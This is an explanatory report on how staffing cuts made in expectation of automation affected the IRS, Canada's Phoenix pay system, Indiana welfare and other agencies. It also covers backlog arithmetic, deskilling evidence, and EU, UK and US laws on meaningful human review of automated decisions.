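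The IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees the use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A third team, under the chief technology officer, was working on 11 AI projects in January 2025. By May it had lost half its staff and two staffing contracts, and had paused or suspended support for 10 of the projects. By February 2026 the IRS had disbanded the team and spread its resources across the IT division.

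The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June 2025, and about 80% of the AI uses involved some contracting. Press reports sometimes confuse this figure with a similar one for IT staff. The subheading of Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* credits GAO with finding that about 40% of IT staff had gone, but the article attributes the figure to the IRS's chief information officer. FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* gives the inspector general's more precise count: 2,497 IT employees, or 29%, had left by January 2026, and the IRS had reassigned another 13% against their will.

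With fewer people left to check the AI, the IRS oversight team stopped reviewing the quality of entries in the agency's list of AI uses and accepted some that gave little more than a name and a contact. GAO found that 62 entries each had at least one quality problem. Oversight also weakened because federal guidance changed, which led the IRS in March 2025 to suspend a separate process in which experts reviewed AI projects before use. The agency brought back central reviews for high-impact uses in February 2026.

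The two losses compound each other most clearly in audit selection. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit, because the programme might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Another said a team could not validate a new AI tool because too few employees were available to collect the audit results needed.

This kind of model learns from past audits, which show whether suspicious returns were wrong. The IRS gets fewer audit results when it has fewer auditors, and it may be unable to retrain its models when tax law changes and people find new ways to underpay. With a worse model, the remaining auditors waste more time on returns that turn out to be correct.

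Much of this evidence comes from interviews with officials, who often described what could happen. GAO did not measure how much worse any model had become. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the AI skills it needs and plan how to fill the gaps.

Despite the losses, the Treasury's chief information officer told all of the department's IT organisations in August 2025 to start using approved AI tools immediately.

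### Rehiring

At the May hearing, Hoyer said he understood that the administration planned to cut another 40,000 IRS jobs. According to Government Executive, the news outlet Nextgov/FCW reported in August that the agency was abandoning planned layoffs and trying to rehire people to fill gaps in "mission critical expertise". The IRS also reinstated about 41% of the recent hires it had sent dismissal notices, although most probationary employees left through a resignation programme.

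By June 2026 the IRS had needed to hire over 2,000 people after cutting its workforce by nearly a third (Cohn 2026, *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*). By October it had made more than 4,000 hires that year, but its headcount was mostly unchanged (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*), so about as many people must have left as joined.

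In 2025 the IRS planned to hire mainly customer support and audit staff in the short term, along with a few computer engineers and scientists, but no one specifically for AI. A hiring freeze also prevented it from using a special power to recruit data scientists quickly. Some of the AI specialists it had dismissed came back, but managers moved many of them to other work because so many colleagues had left.

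### The 2026 filing season

The 2025 filing season had largely escaped the cuts, partly because the administration made employees working on it wait until after the filing deadline to take a buyout. The 2026 season was the first full test of the cuts. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps people resolve problems with the agency, says in *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) that the IRS did better than expected in most respects. The IRS processed about 139 million individual returns and issued more than 90 million refunds while implementing major tax law changes. About 98% of the returns were electronic, and the service credits improved technology as a main reason for the success. This is good evidence for Bessent's view that the agency could handle routine returns with fewer people.

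People who needed help from an employee did worse.

| Phone line | Calls received | Share answered by an employee | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines, 2025 season | 50.2 million | 25% | 8 |
| All lines, 2026 season | 48.1 million | 21% | 14 |
| Payment plans and unpaid tax, 2026 | 3.4 million | 31% | 45 |
| Identity checks on suspended returns, 2026 | 2.4 million | 19% | 20 |

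IRS employees answered 20% fewer calls than the year before. The part of the IRS that serves taxpayers had lost 21% of its staff, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*. The two figures may be similar partly by coincidence, because the IRS also moved some employees from phones to paperwork.

The last row of the table concerns people who need a human to check an automated decision. IRS filters suspended more than 14 million returns during the season, about one in ten. GAO describes one AI system that pauses a refund without human review if the return may involve identity theft. An employee later examines the risk factors and decides whether to release the money. Taxpayers whose returns are suspended for suspected identity theft may have to phone to prove who they are, and employees answered fewer than one in five of those calls. The share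 of callers who eventually got through was probably higher, since many will have called more than once.

The IRS does not say how many of the 14 million returns needed an employee's attention. If all of them did, each minute of review per return would require about 163 employees working for a year, assuming 215 working days with 400 usable minutes each. The filters can suspend returns at the same rate however few employees are available, and taxpayers wait for their refunds while the returns are suspended. More than a million people did not get their refunds within the normal processing time and waited an average of about five and a half weeks.

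Victims of identity theft waited far longer, about 20 months, and more than half a million of their cases were still open at the end of the season. The delays began before the staff cuts, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service had already been reporting on them for three years. The service lost a quarter of its own staff in 2025.

The IRS's usual measure of phone service, which was 73% for the season, would not have shown most of these difficulties. It covers only one group of phone lines, which leaves out two of the three busiest, including the one for identity checks. It also excludes callers who hang up before joining a queue and callers the system sends to an automated answer.

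In earlier years the IRS had also wasted staff time by setting high targets for the same measure. Employees spent more than a million hours a year waiting for the phone to ring while paperwork piled up. The IRS then lowered the targets on the recommendation of the Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins. She says this helped many people whose letters and account problems might otherwise have waited much longer. Bessent was therefore right that the agency could use some of its employees' time better, and lowering the targets was one way to do it.

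### Fewer audits and less money from them

The cuts had a clearer effect on audits. By January 2026, the IRS had 17,517 employees in auditing and collection, almost 10,000 (about 36%) fewer than in the 2024 financial year. It collected $6.5 billion from audits in the year to September 2025, 35% less than the year before. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* takes these figures from an inspector general's report of August 2026.

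The agency started 26% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000 and 30% fewer of business partnerships, but 17% more of large companies. It may recover some of the lost revenue later, because audits can take years to finish. But the inspector general warned that the effects of losing staff might become more apparent over time, which would make the eventual loss larger.

Total tax receipts rose by 4.2% to $5.3 trillion, in line with Bessent's forecast that collections would remain robust. But audits produce only about 0.12% of that total, so receipts can grow even when auditing collapses, and they are a poor measure of whether the IRS still catches people who underpay.

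Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion, more than the $2.5 billion the administration proposed to cut from the IRS's 2026 budget. The figures cover different years, and some of the missing revenue may only be late, so the comparison does not prove that the staff cuts lost money overall. It does suggest that estimates of their savings should account for the tax that auditors would have collected.

### Staff cuts across the government

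Other federal agencies also shrank in 2025. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), nearly 378,000 employees left 22 major agencies during the year and about 127,000 joined. The agencies' combined workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11%, between December 2024 and January 2026. Eighteen of the 22 lost over 10% of their staff. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by about 1% and the Department of Education by more than 45%.

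While cutting staff, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in a government inventory for 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. These totals do not show that AI replaced the people who left. GAO attributes the staff reductions mainly to presidential directives, which agencies carried out through incentives to leave, layoffs and limits on hiring.

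The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services uses AI to choose which health claims people examine. It handles 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. If they had to look at every claim, each would have 8,000 to 10,000 a day, or about three seconds per claim. Instead, about 250 AI models flag suspicious billing, and investigators, lawyers and inspector general staff spend hours on the riskiest cases. The agency reports that it recovers or saves $14 for every dollar it spends on preventing fraud. Reviewers have time to disagree with the software about a flagged claim, but they may never see a fraudulent claim that the models miss.

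### Faster claims at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs is a more favourable example of automation than the IRS, because its software was already helping staff with benefits claims. FedTech credits the department's Automated Decision Support system with helping to cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81. The claims backlog fell below 100,000 for the first time since 2020.

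The magazine is a trade publication and is sometimes too generous. It praises the IRS for investing in AI that translates old computer code before adding other tools, although GAO found that the IRS had retired two such tools by September 2025. Its figures for Veterans Affairs don't show how much of the improvement came from the software, and a change in staffing, overtime or quotas could also have shortened the average.

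Processing time also differs from the time a reviewer spends on a claim, since a claim may spend most of the 81 days waiting. If staff are almost fully occupied, software that saved reviewers a few minutes per claim could take weeks off the average, and so could a quota that forced them to skip a few minutes of checking.

The department reports that it decides 94% of individual issues correctly, but only 83% of whole claims. The gap probably arises because one claim can cover several medical conditions, and a mistake on any of them makes the claim wrong. If each issue has a 94% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, a claim with three issues has an 83% chance (0.94³) of being entirely right. By the lower figure, which is closer to what a veteran experiences, about one claim in six contains an error.

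Ryan Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told a House committee that "quality must be treated more substantially than speed". His concern is reasonable, but the published rates are not enough to establish that faster processing caused the errors. FedTech gives no accuracy rate for the period when claims took 141 days. A fair test would compare the share of fully correct claims before and after the department introduced the software, and record how many claims each employee had to finish in a day.

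## Why staffing cuts made for automation are hard to reverse

An organisation that cuts too many posts can hire again, but rehiring is slower than cutting, and unfinished work piles up in the meantime. Michigan put trained staff back on fraud decisions after problems with MiDAS, its automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. Denmark's tax agency recruited hundreds of people after it closed EFI, its automated debt-collection system. The IRS made more than 4,000 hires in 2026, but its headcount hardly changed.

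### A backlog outlasts the cut

Suppose an office receives 100 cases a day and has ten reviewers who each finish ten. It cuts three posts because it expects software to do their work, but the software fails. The remaining seven finish 70 cases a day, so after a year of 250 working days, 7,500 cases are waiting.

If the office then restores all three posts, it again finishes 100 cases a day, which is exactly the number that arrive. The 7,500 cases stay, and each new one waits about 75 working days for its turn. To clear them, the office needs more reviewers than it had before the cut:

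working days to clear the backlog = cases waiting ÷ (cases finished a day − cases arriving a day)

| Reviewers | Cases finished a day | Working days to clear 7,500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Never |
| 11 | 110 | 750 |
| 12 | 120 | 375 |
| 13 | 130 | 250 |

In every row that clears the backlog, the extra work comes to 750 reviewer-days, or three people for a year. The office saved the same amount of labour by cutting three posts for a year. The cut only postponed the work, and the office also has to pay for recruitment and training.

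If the office takes a second year to find and train people, 15,000 cases will be waiting, and eleven reviewers will need six years to clear them. Old cases may also take longer to review than new ones, because documents go missing and later events depend on the unfinished decision.

If managers instead tell the seven reviewers to keep up by spending less time on each case, no backlog forms and managers see no sign in the figures that the office needs to rehire. A visible backlog would at least give them an argument for more staff.

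### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. Pay advisers entered changes such as promotions and overtime, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. The government planned to move this work for 46 departments and agencies to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and to automate much of it with ordinary payroll software called Phoenix. The advisers did much more than check the software's output, but the case is relevant here because the government removed advisers before it knew whether the software could replace them.

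By early 2016 the government had eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions and created 550 at Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers. It expected to save about $70 million a year (Canadian dollars, until the account turns to Indiana). The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces most of this saving to one assumption, the number of employees whose pay each adviser could handle:

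advisers needed = employees ÷ employees per adviser

| Basis | Employees per adviser | Advisers needed for 184,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with Phoenix | 400 | 460 |
| Forecast after the move, before Phoenix | 200 | 920 |
| Average before the move | 184 | 1,000 |
| Actual figure at Miramichi, July 2015 | 150 | About 1,230 |

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, knew the last figure seven months before the launch. At that rate the centre could handle pay for about 69,000 employees, but it was already responsible for 92,000. The project's executives still gave it the other 92,000 without hiring more advisers or revising the expected saving.

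Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies in February 2016 and in the other 67 in April. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) estimates that 30% of employees had an error in their pay that April and 51% a year later. By June 2017, the government owed 51,000 underpaid employees $228 million, and 59,000 overpaid employees owed it $295 million. Unfinished pay requests at the centre rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500. The centre finished more requests than it received in only two of the 16 months after the launch.

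Phoenix's pay problems had causes besides staffing. To stay within budget, the executives had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay. They had also cancelled the pilot, because Phoenix still had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. Advisers could not use parts of Phoenix on about half of working days, because entering some data while it calculated pay caused errors. Departments that had kept their own advisers also struggled.

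But the shortage at Miramichi began before the software arrived. Unfinished requests there rose from 41,800 to 95,600 in the year before the launch. Some of that growth came from departments transferring their files to the centre, but advisers were already complaining about their workload. If 1,200 experienced advisers had still been in place, Phoenix would have made the same miscalculations, but more people would have been available to correct them.

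### Money that has left the budget

A government usually plans next year's spending by starting from this year's, called the baseline. Once it removes the money for a post, restoring the post looks like new spending, which the department has to justify against other requests.

Canada had an advantage here because it had planned to cut departments' budgets over three financial years, and the repairs began during the first. In autumn 2016 and spring 2017 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees government spending, told departments they could keep the $210 million it had planned to take. Departments still expected to spend $540 million on pay problems over the three years, $330 million more than they were allowed to keep. The $540 million equalled nearly eight years of the planned savings, and the auditors thought the final cost would be much higher.

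By then departments had hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 people on top of the 550 at Miramichi, more than the number of posts the government had eliminated. Rehiring was therefore possible, but only after a crisis that affected most employees in the departments the centre served.

Before the launch, officials had twice treated asking for more money as something to avoid. In 2012, IBM, the contractor, told the department that the software would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The department cut functions from the software instead of asking for more. In a January 2016 briefing to senior officials, it listed the need to ask for additional funding as one of the risks of delaying the launch.

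Rehired staff may also remain temporary. Cimellaro (2026) reports in *Feds extend contracts for over 750 pay centre employees* that the government extended these workers' contracts only to the end of 2026, ten years after the launch. Short contracts make it easier to cut staff once the backlog is gone, but also give trained advisers a reason to look for permanent jobs elsewhere.

### Recruits and the people who could train them

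Many experienced advisers did not move to New Brunswick, so the centre had to hire people new to the work. Six months after hiring ended, each of its advisers handled on average 18% fewer employees' files than departmental advisers had before the move, which the auditors blamed largely on lack of training and experience. The auditors did not measure how long a recruit took to reach the old average. In a later survey of pay advisers in Miramichi, temporary offices and two departments, respondents said they had too little training and often did not know why Phoenix had rejected their entries.

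Training also takes time from the people who can already do the job. Suppose the invented office hires six recruits, and three of its seven remaining reviewers spend half their time teaching them. Until the recruits can work alone, the office finishes 55 cases a day instead of 70. If that takes six months, or 125 working days, the backlog grows by 5,625 cases, compared with 3,750 if the office had hired nobody. A manager who judges the hiring by its first six months will conclude that it made things worse.

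The calculation assumes that the recruits stay. The UK's asylum caseworkers typically leave after about 11 months, so an office with similar turnover would lose many recruits soon after training them. The calculation also assumes that someone is left to train them. When departures are voluntary, the most experienced people may leave first, because they have the best chances of finding another job or are close to retirement. Denmark's tax agency did not know which skills it had lost.

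### Lost practice

The staff who remain may also lose some of their ability to work without the system. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor worked with or without AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool arrived.

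| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in examinations without AI was statistically significant. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the finding does not come from beginners who had never learned to work alone. The researchers suggest that regular use of the tool may make doctors less attentive without it.

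Critics have pointed out that the centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if the centres had not installed AI, much as radiologists make more errors on busy shifts. The comparison also covers different patients at different times, and the researchers could adjust only for the characteristics they had recorded. The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because doctors using AI found somewhat fewer adenomas than the same group had found earlier without it, although chance could explain that difference. If it was not chance, either the doctors had become worse even with help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

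The study is therefore suggestive evidence of lost skill, though three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose much. Benefits and claims reviewers might lose more, because the colonoscopy doctors still examined about half their patients without AI, while a reviewer who confirms ready-made recommendations may never decide a case from scratch. An office could test this, and keep staff in practice, by giving them a few files each week without the system's recommendation and comparing their decisions over time.

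### Discarded procedures and contracts

Canada might have limited the damage by keeping the old pay system running. Two weeks before the launch, the consultancy Gartner delivered a report recommending that the government start with a few departments with simple pay needs and run both systems in parallel. Officials could then have compared the two systems' results and kept paying people from the old one if Phoenix failed. The executives did not consider the report before going live.

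By then the cuts had made its advice difficult to follow. The department had told senior officials that delay was risky partly because it lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running. It had cut the posts because it assumed Phoenix would work, and the lack of staff then became an argument for launching Phoenix whether or not it worked.

Contracts can tie an agency to a failed system too. IBM's initial $5.7 million contract grew through amendments to more than $650 million, according to PIPSC (2026), a union that represents federal professionals and wants more work kept in-house. An agency that no longer has staff who can do the work by hand negotiates with the supplier from a weak position.

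In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year agreement worth about US$1.3 billion for IBM and its subcontractors to modernise applications for food stamps, Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes) and cash assistance. Call centres and online forms took over much of the work of local caseworkers, and about 1,500 state employees moved to a subcontractor, Affiliated Computer Services. Applicants complained of lost documents, long waits and wrongful refusals. The state stopped the expansion after introducing the process in 59 of its 92 counties, and in October 2009 Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the contract, cancelled it.

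Indiana adopted what it called a hybrid instead of returning to the old process. The hybrid brought back local caseworkers and face-to-face contact but kept the call centres and electronic files. The change was probably easier because the state kept ACS, where many of the former state caseworkers worked, and because a third of the counties had never left the old process.

Cancelling the contract was still expensive. Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010, and the state's Supreme Court decided in 2016 that IBM had seriously breached the contract. The state still owed IBM about $49.5 million, including $40 million for taking over its subcontracts. In 2017, a trial court subtracted this from the state's damages and ordered IBM to pay the remaining amount, about $78 million. A state with a weaker case, or less money for lawyers, might have kept the contract.

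### Phoenix ten years later

In the year to March 2026, Canada's pay centre received about 1.37 million transactions and finished about 1.49 million, or about 108 for every 100 received. This is close to the rate in the second row of the backlog table. The totals come from monthly figures in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (Reza, 2026), a briefing by the department's deputy minister. Staff still processed 77% of the transactions by hand.

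At the end of that period, 206,000 transactions were waiting, 412,000 fewer than at the peak in January 2018. About 74,000 were still within the centre's deadlines, but 92,000 were over a year old. In the last month of the period, the centre finished 10,000 more transactions than it received. At that pace, it would need 13 more months to clear the 132,000 overdue ones.

If 10% more transactions had arrived that month and the centre had finished the same number, the surplus would have been 600 instead of 10,000. At that rate, clearing the overdue cases would take about 18 years. Transactions are likely to increase because the government is cutting its own workforce, and every departure creates pay transactions. The Public Service Alliance of Canada, another union, said that 2,273 of its members had received notices that they might lose their jobs between the November 2025 budget and January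 2026, according to Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026). The government extended the 750 contracts to prepare for this increase. Reza says the department will adjust its priorities to keep the backlog stable.

The department reports that pay accuracy averaged 98.4% at the end of 2025. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay (for temporarily filling a senior post) in the 2024–25 financial year. The first figure probably counts payments, while the second counts employees with at least one error among about 26 payments a year. If each payment had a 98.4% chance of being right and errors were independent, about 34% of employees would have at least one error in a year.

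The auditors also found that the department stops the clock while advisers wait for documents or check their work, so its reported processing times are shorter than employees' actual waits. They attribute about two-thirds of the errors they examined to data entry and one-third to delays, so clearing the backlog would not remove most of those errors.

The centre and its advisers cost $318.4 million in 2025–26, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). That is more than four times the yearly saving the government once expected, though it covers more employees and reflects ten years of inflation. PIPSC puts total spending on Phoenix's failures since 2017 at nearly $5 billion.

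Software may eventually take over more of the work. The department planned to use AI to build automation for 160,000 cases between April 2025 and June 2026. By the end of December, nine months into the 15-month plan, it had completed 9%, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. It had closed 72% of the old backlog cases it planned to close in the same period. A pay centre that had cut advisers in April 2025 to match the AI target would have been short of staff again.

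The government is preparing to replace Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the move. Three organisations are due to switch first, in 2027–28, and Phoenix will keep running until every organisation has moved. This is much more cautious than the 2016 rollout, which had two launches in two months.

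In January 2026, however, the department brought the final date forward by about three years, to March 2031, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems for so long. The auditors warn that this leaves less time for testing and for clearing the backlog, and that unfinished transactions could carry old errors into the new system. The earlier date also shortens the period in which the government can easily change its mind.

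### When a cut can be reversed

Companies have reversed some cuts quickly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and let the workers keep their jobs. Most of them were still there, so the bank had lost few of their skills.

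Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further before changing course. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. This was only a partial reversal, because Klarna kept the assistant and was adding people for customers who wanted to talk to one. Both companies were also hiring for work that people can learn faster than pay rules or benefits law, so neither case shows that a tax agency could replace its auditors as easily.

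| Case | Delay before reversal | What remained of the old arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | About a month | The staff, who could stay in their jobs |
| Indiana | Nearly three years after the contract | The old process in 33 counties, and former caseworkers at ACS |
| Phoenix | About a year before large-scale hiring | Advisers in departments outside the pay centre, but not the old software |

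The cases suggest that a cut is easiest to undo when it is recent and covers only part of the work, and when the old process is still running. These conditions tend to occur together, so three cases are too few to tell which matters most. An agency can create them by removing posts in stages, after the software has handled real cases for a set period, and by keeping some offices or regions on the old process until then.

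Delaying all of the Phoenix staffing cuts by a year would have cost about $70 million, plus the expense of running two systems, while the first three years of repairs cost $540 million. Better staffing would not have fixed the software, so assume that the delay would have avoided only half of the repair bill. It would then have been worth it if the chance of a serious failure was above 26% (70 ÷ 270), ignoring the cost of the second system. The auditors later sampled 111 of the functions that Phoenix was supposed to have and found that 30 were missing at launch and that about a fifth of the other 81 had failed the department's tests beforehand.

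## Laws and official guidance on how much time a reviewer must have

European data protection law puts stricter rules on decisions that a computer makes alone, and a decision can fall under those rules even if a person signed it. If an office has so few reviewers that they only have time to sign, its decisions may therefore legally count as automated, even if its managers did not intend that.

### Decisions that count as solely automated

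Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must itself provide suitable safeguards.

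Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation cannot avoid it just by putting a clerk at the end of the process. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted in the Dutch authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". According to the Dutch draft, nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

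In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that the staff's part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The ruling set no minimum review time, but it does suggest that a company relying on human review should be able to prove what its reviewers did. A log of review times could strengthen or weaken the company's case.

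The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22A does not mention time, but the Act lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, and they could use that power to set a minimum review time.

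The reform also reduced the legal consequences of inadequate human review, because UK organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they apply the safeguards in Article 22C. They must inform the person, hear their objections, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. An employer whose managers rubber-stamp rejections can therefore comply by admitting that the process is automated. Rejected candidates would then have a right to ask for a review, but that right helps only those who know about it and use it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

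### What regulators say about time and caseload

The ICO asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. These criteria do not include time, but the ICO's findings on recruitment do address caseload. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when applications piled up. Most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that many decisions were solely automated in practice. The ICO also rejected the idea that designing a scoring tool counts as involvement in each later decision.

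The ICO applies its test to each candidate separately, so an employer cannot rely on the average review time in its defence. Suppose a manager has 400 minutes for 200 applications, or two minutes each. He spends eight minutes on each of the 45 that the tool scored highest, which leaves 40 minutes for the other 155, or about 15 seconds each. More than three-quarters of the applicants may have received a solely automated decision, although the average is still two minutes.

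The EDPS addresses time more directly and recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review". The amount depends on the task, since a reviewer can quickly confirm that an image shows a person driving but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The EDPS gives no number of minutes and no method for finding one, and it states that its paper is not a legal interpretation. It suggests, as a default, that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should design its oversight as if the system were operating alone.

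The EDPS also describes an experiment in which time was probably not the main problem. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending and gave some of them AI recommendations, either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. The participants were generally no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and more time would not change what reviewers think their employer wants.

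### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has its own rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, public benefits, credit scoring and asylum. Article 14 requires the company that supplies a system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might read "support" as including enough time, but the article does not mention review time or caseload.

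The closest thing to a staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The rule sets the number of reviewers but not how much time they must have. Levitina (2024) concludes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers within an organisation's governance.

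Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide protection against token review in these fields.

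### US laws on insurance refusals

Several American states have responded to automated insurance refusals by specifying who must decide. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgment. That year, Texas barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make these refusals, even in part.

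None of the three laws sets a minimum number of minutes. California does set deadlines, normally five business days for a request made before treatment, but these limit only the maximum time a decision may take. Still, a duty to consider particular documents implies some minimum. A court would not need a rule about minutes to see that a doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds without opening the file cannot have considered the patient's history. A doctor who skims the file for 30 seconds would be much harder to challenge.

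These laws also have limited reach, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the UnitedHealth case.

### Poland's four-minute interviews

Poland's profiling of unemployed people, which ran from 2014 to 2019, is one of the few systems for which researchers have published both the override rate and the time per person. The software sorted people into three profiles using 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from its own records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third landed in profile III and got almost no help finding work.

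Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014. In one understaffed office, interviews took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day, which fills seven to eight hours without a break. The national average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to ministry statistics. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes at most, which allows an average of no more than 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions.

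One of those questions, about what made it hard to find work, had 22 possible answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record. The ministry advised counsellors not to show clients the list, so clients had to think of the listed answers unprompted. They could not see what the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile.

Counsellors changed the software's result in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. At that rate, a counsellor doing 65 interviews a day would make about two changes a week. They had to type a justification for each change and saw a warning that the system recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low rate partly to the time the justification took and partly to the ministry's ability to check it. The two causes are hard to separate, and more time would have removed only the first.

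The rate also understates how often counsellors influenced the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could choose a different answer during the interview, and the system would log no override. This discretion did not always help the client. Some counsellors recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or "health restrictions", while others made sure such a person ended up in profile III regardless of the score.

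Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. According to AlgorithmWatch, 80% of local job centres wanted it changed and 44% said it was useless in their daily work. The Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the data used for profiling should have been set out in an act of parliament. The government abolished the system in 2019.

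The worst flaw was that the ministry had tuned the formula to produce fixed proportions, at first 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and later 15%, 70% and 15%. No counsellor could have corrected this. With an hour for each client, a counsellor might have noticed that one person was in the wrong profile, but not that the formula was rationing places.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

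Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some require that staff be free to depart from the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

His first objection is that people are bad at this work, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores that favour release, and are harsher towards Black defendants when they do. Explaining an algorithm's output to reviewers can make them trust it more, even when it is wrong.

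Green's second objection is that if reviewers cannot catch the errors, a rule that requires human review reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on frontline staff, who had little power over the design. Green thinks an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped. He proposes that an agency justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public review and approve the justification before the system starts.

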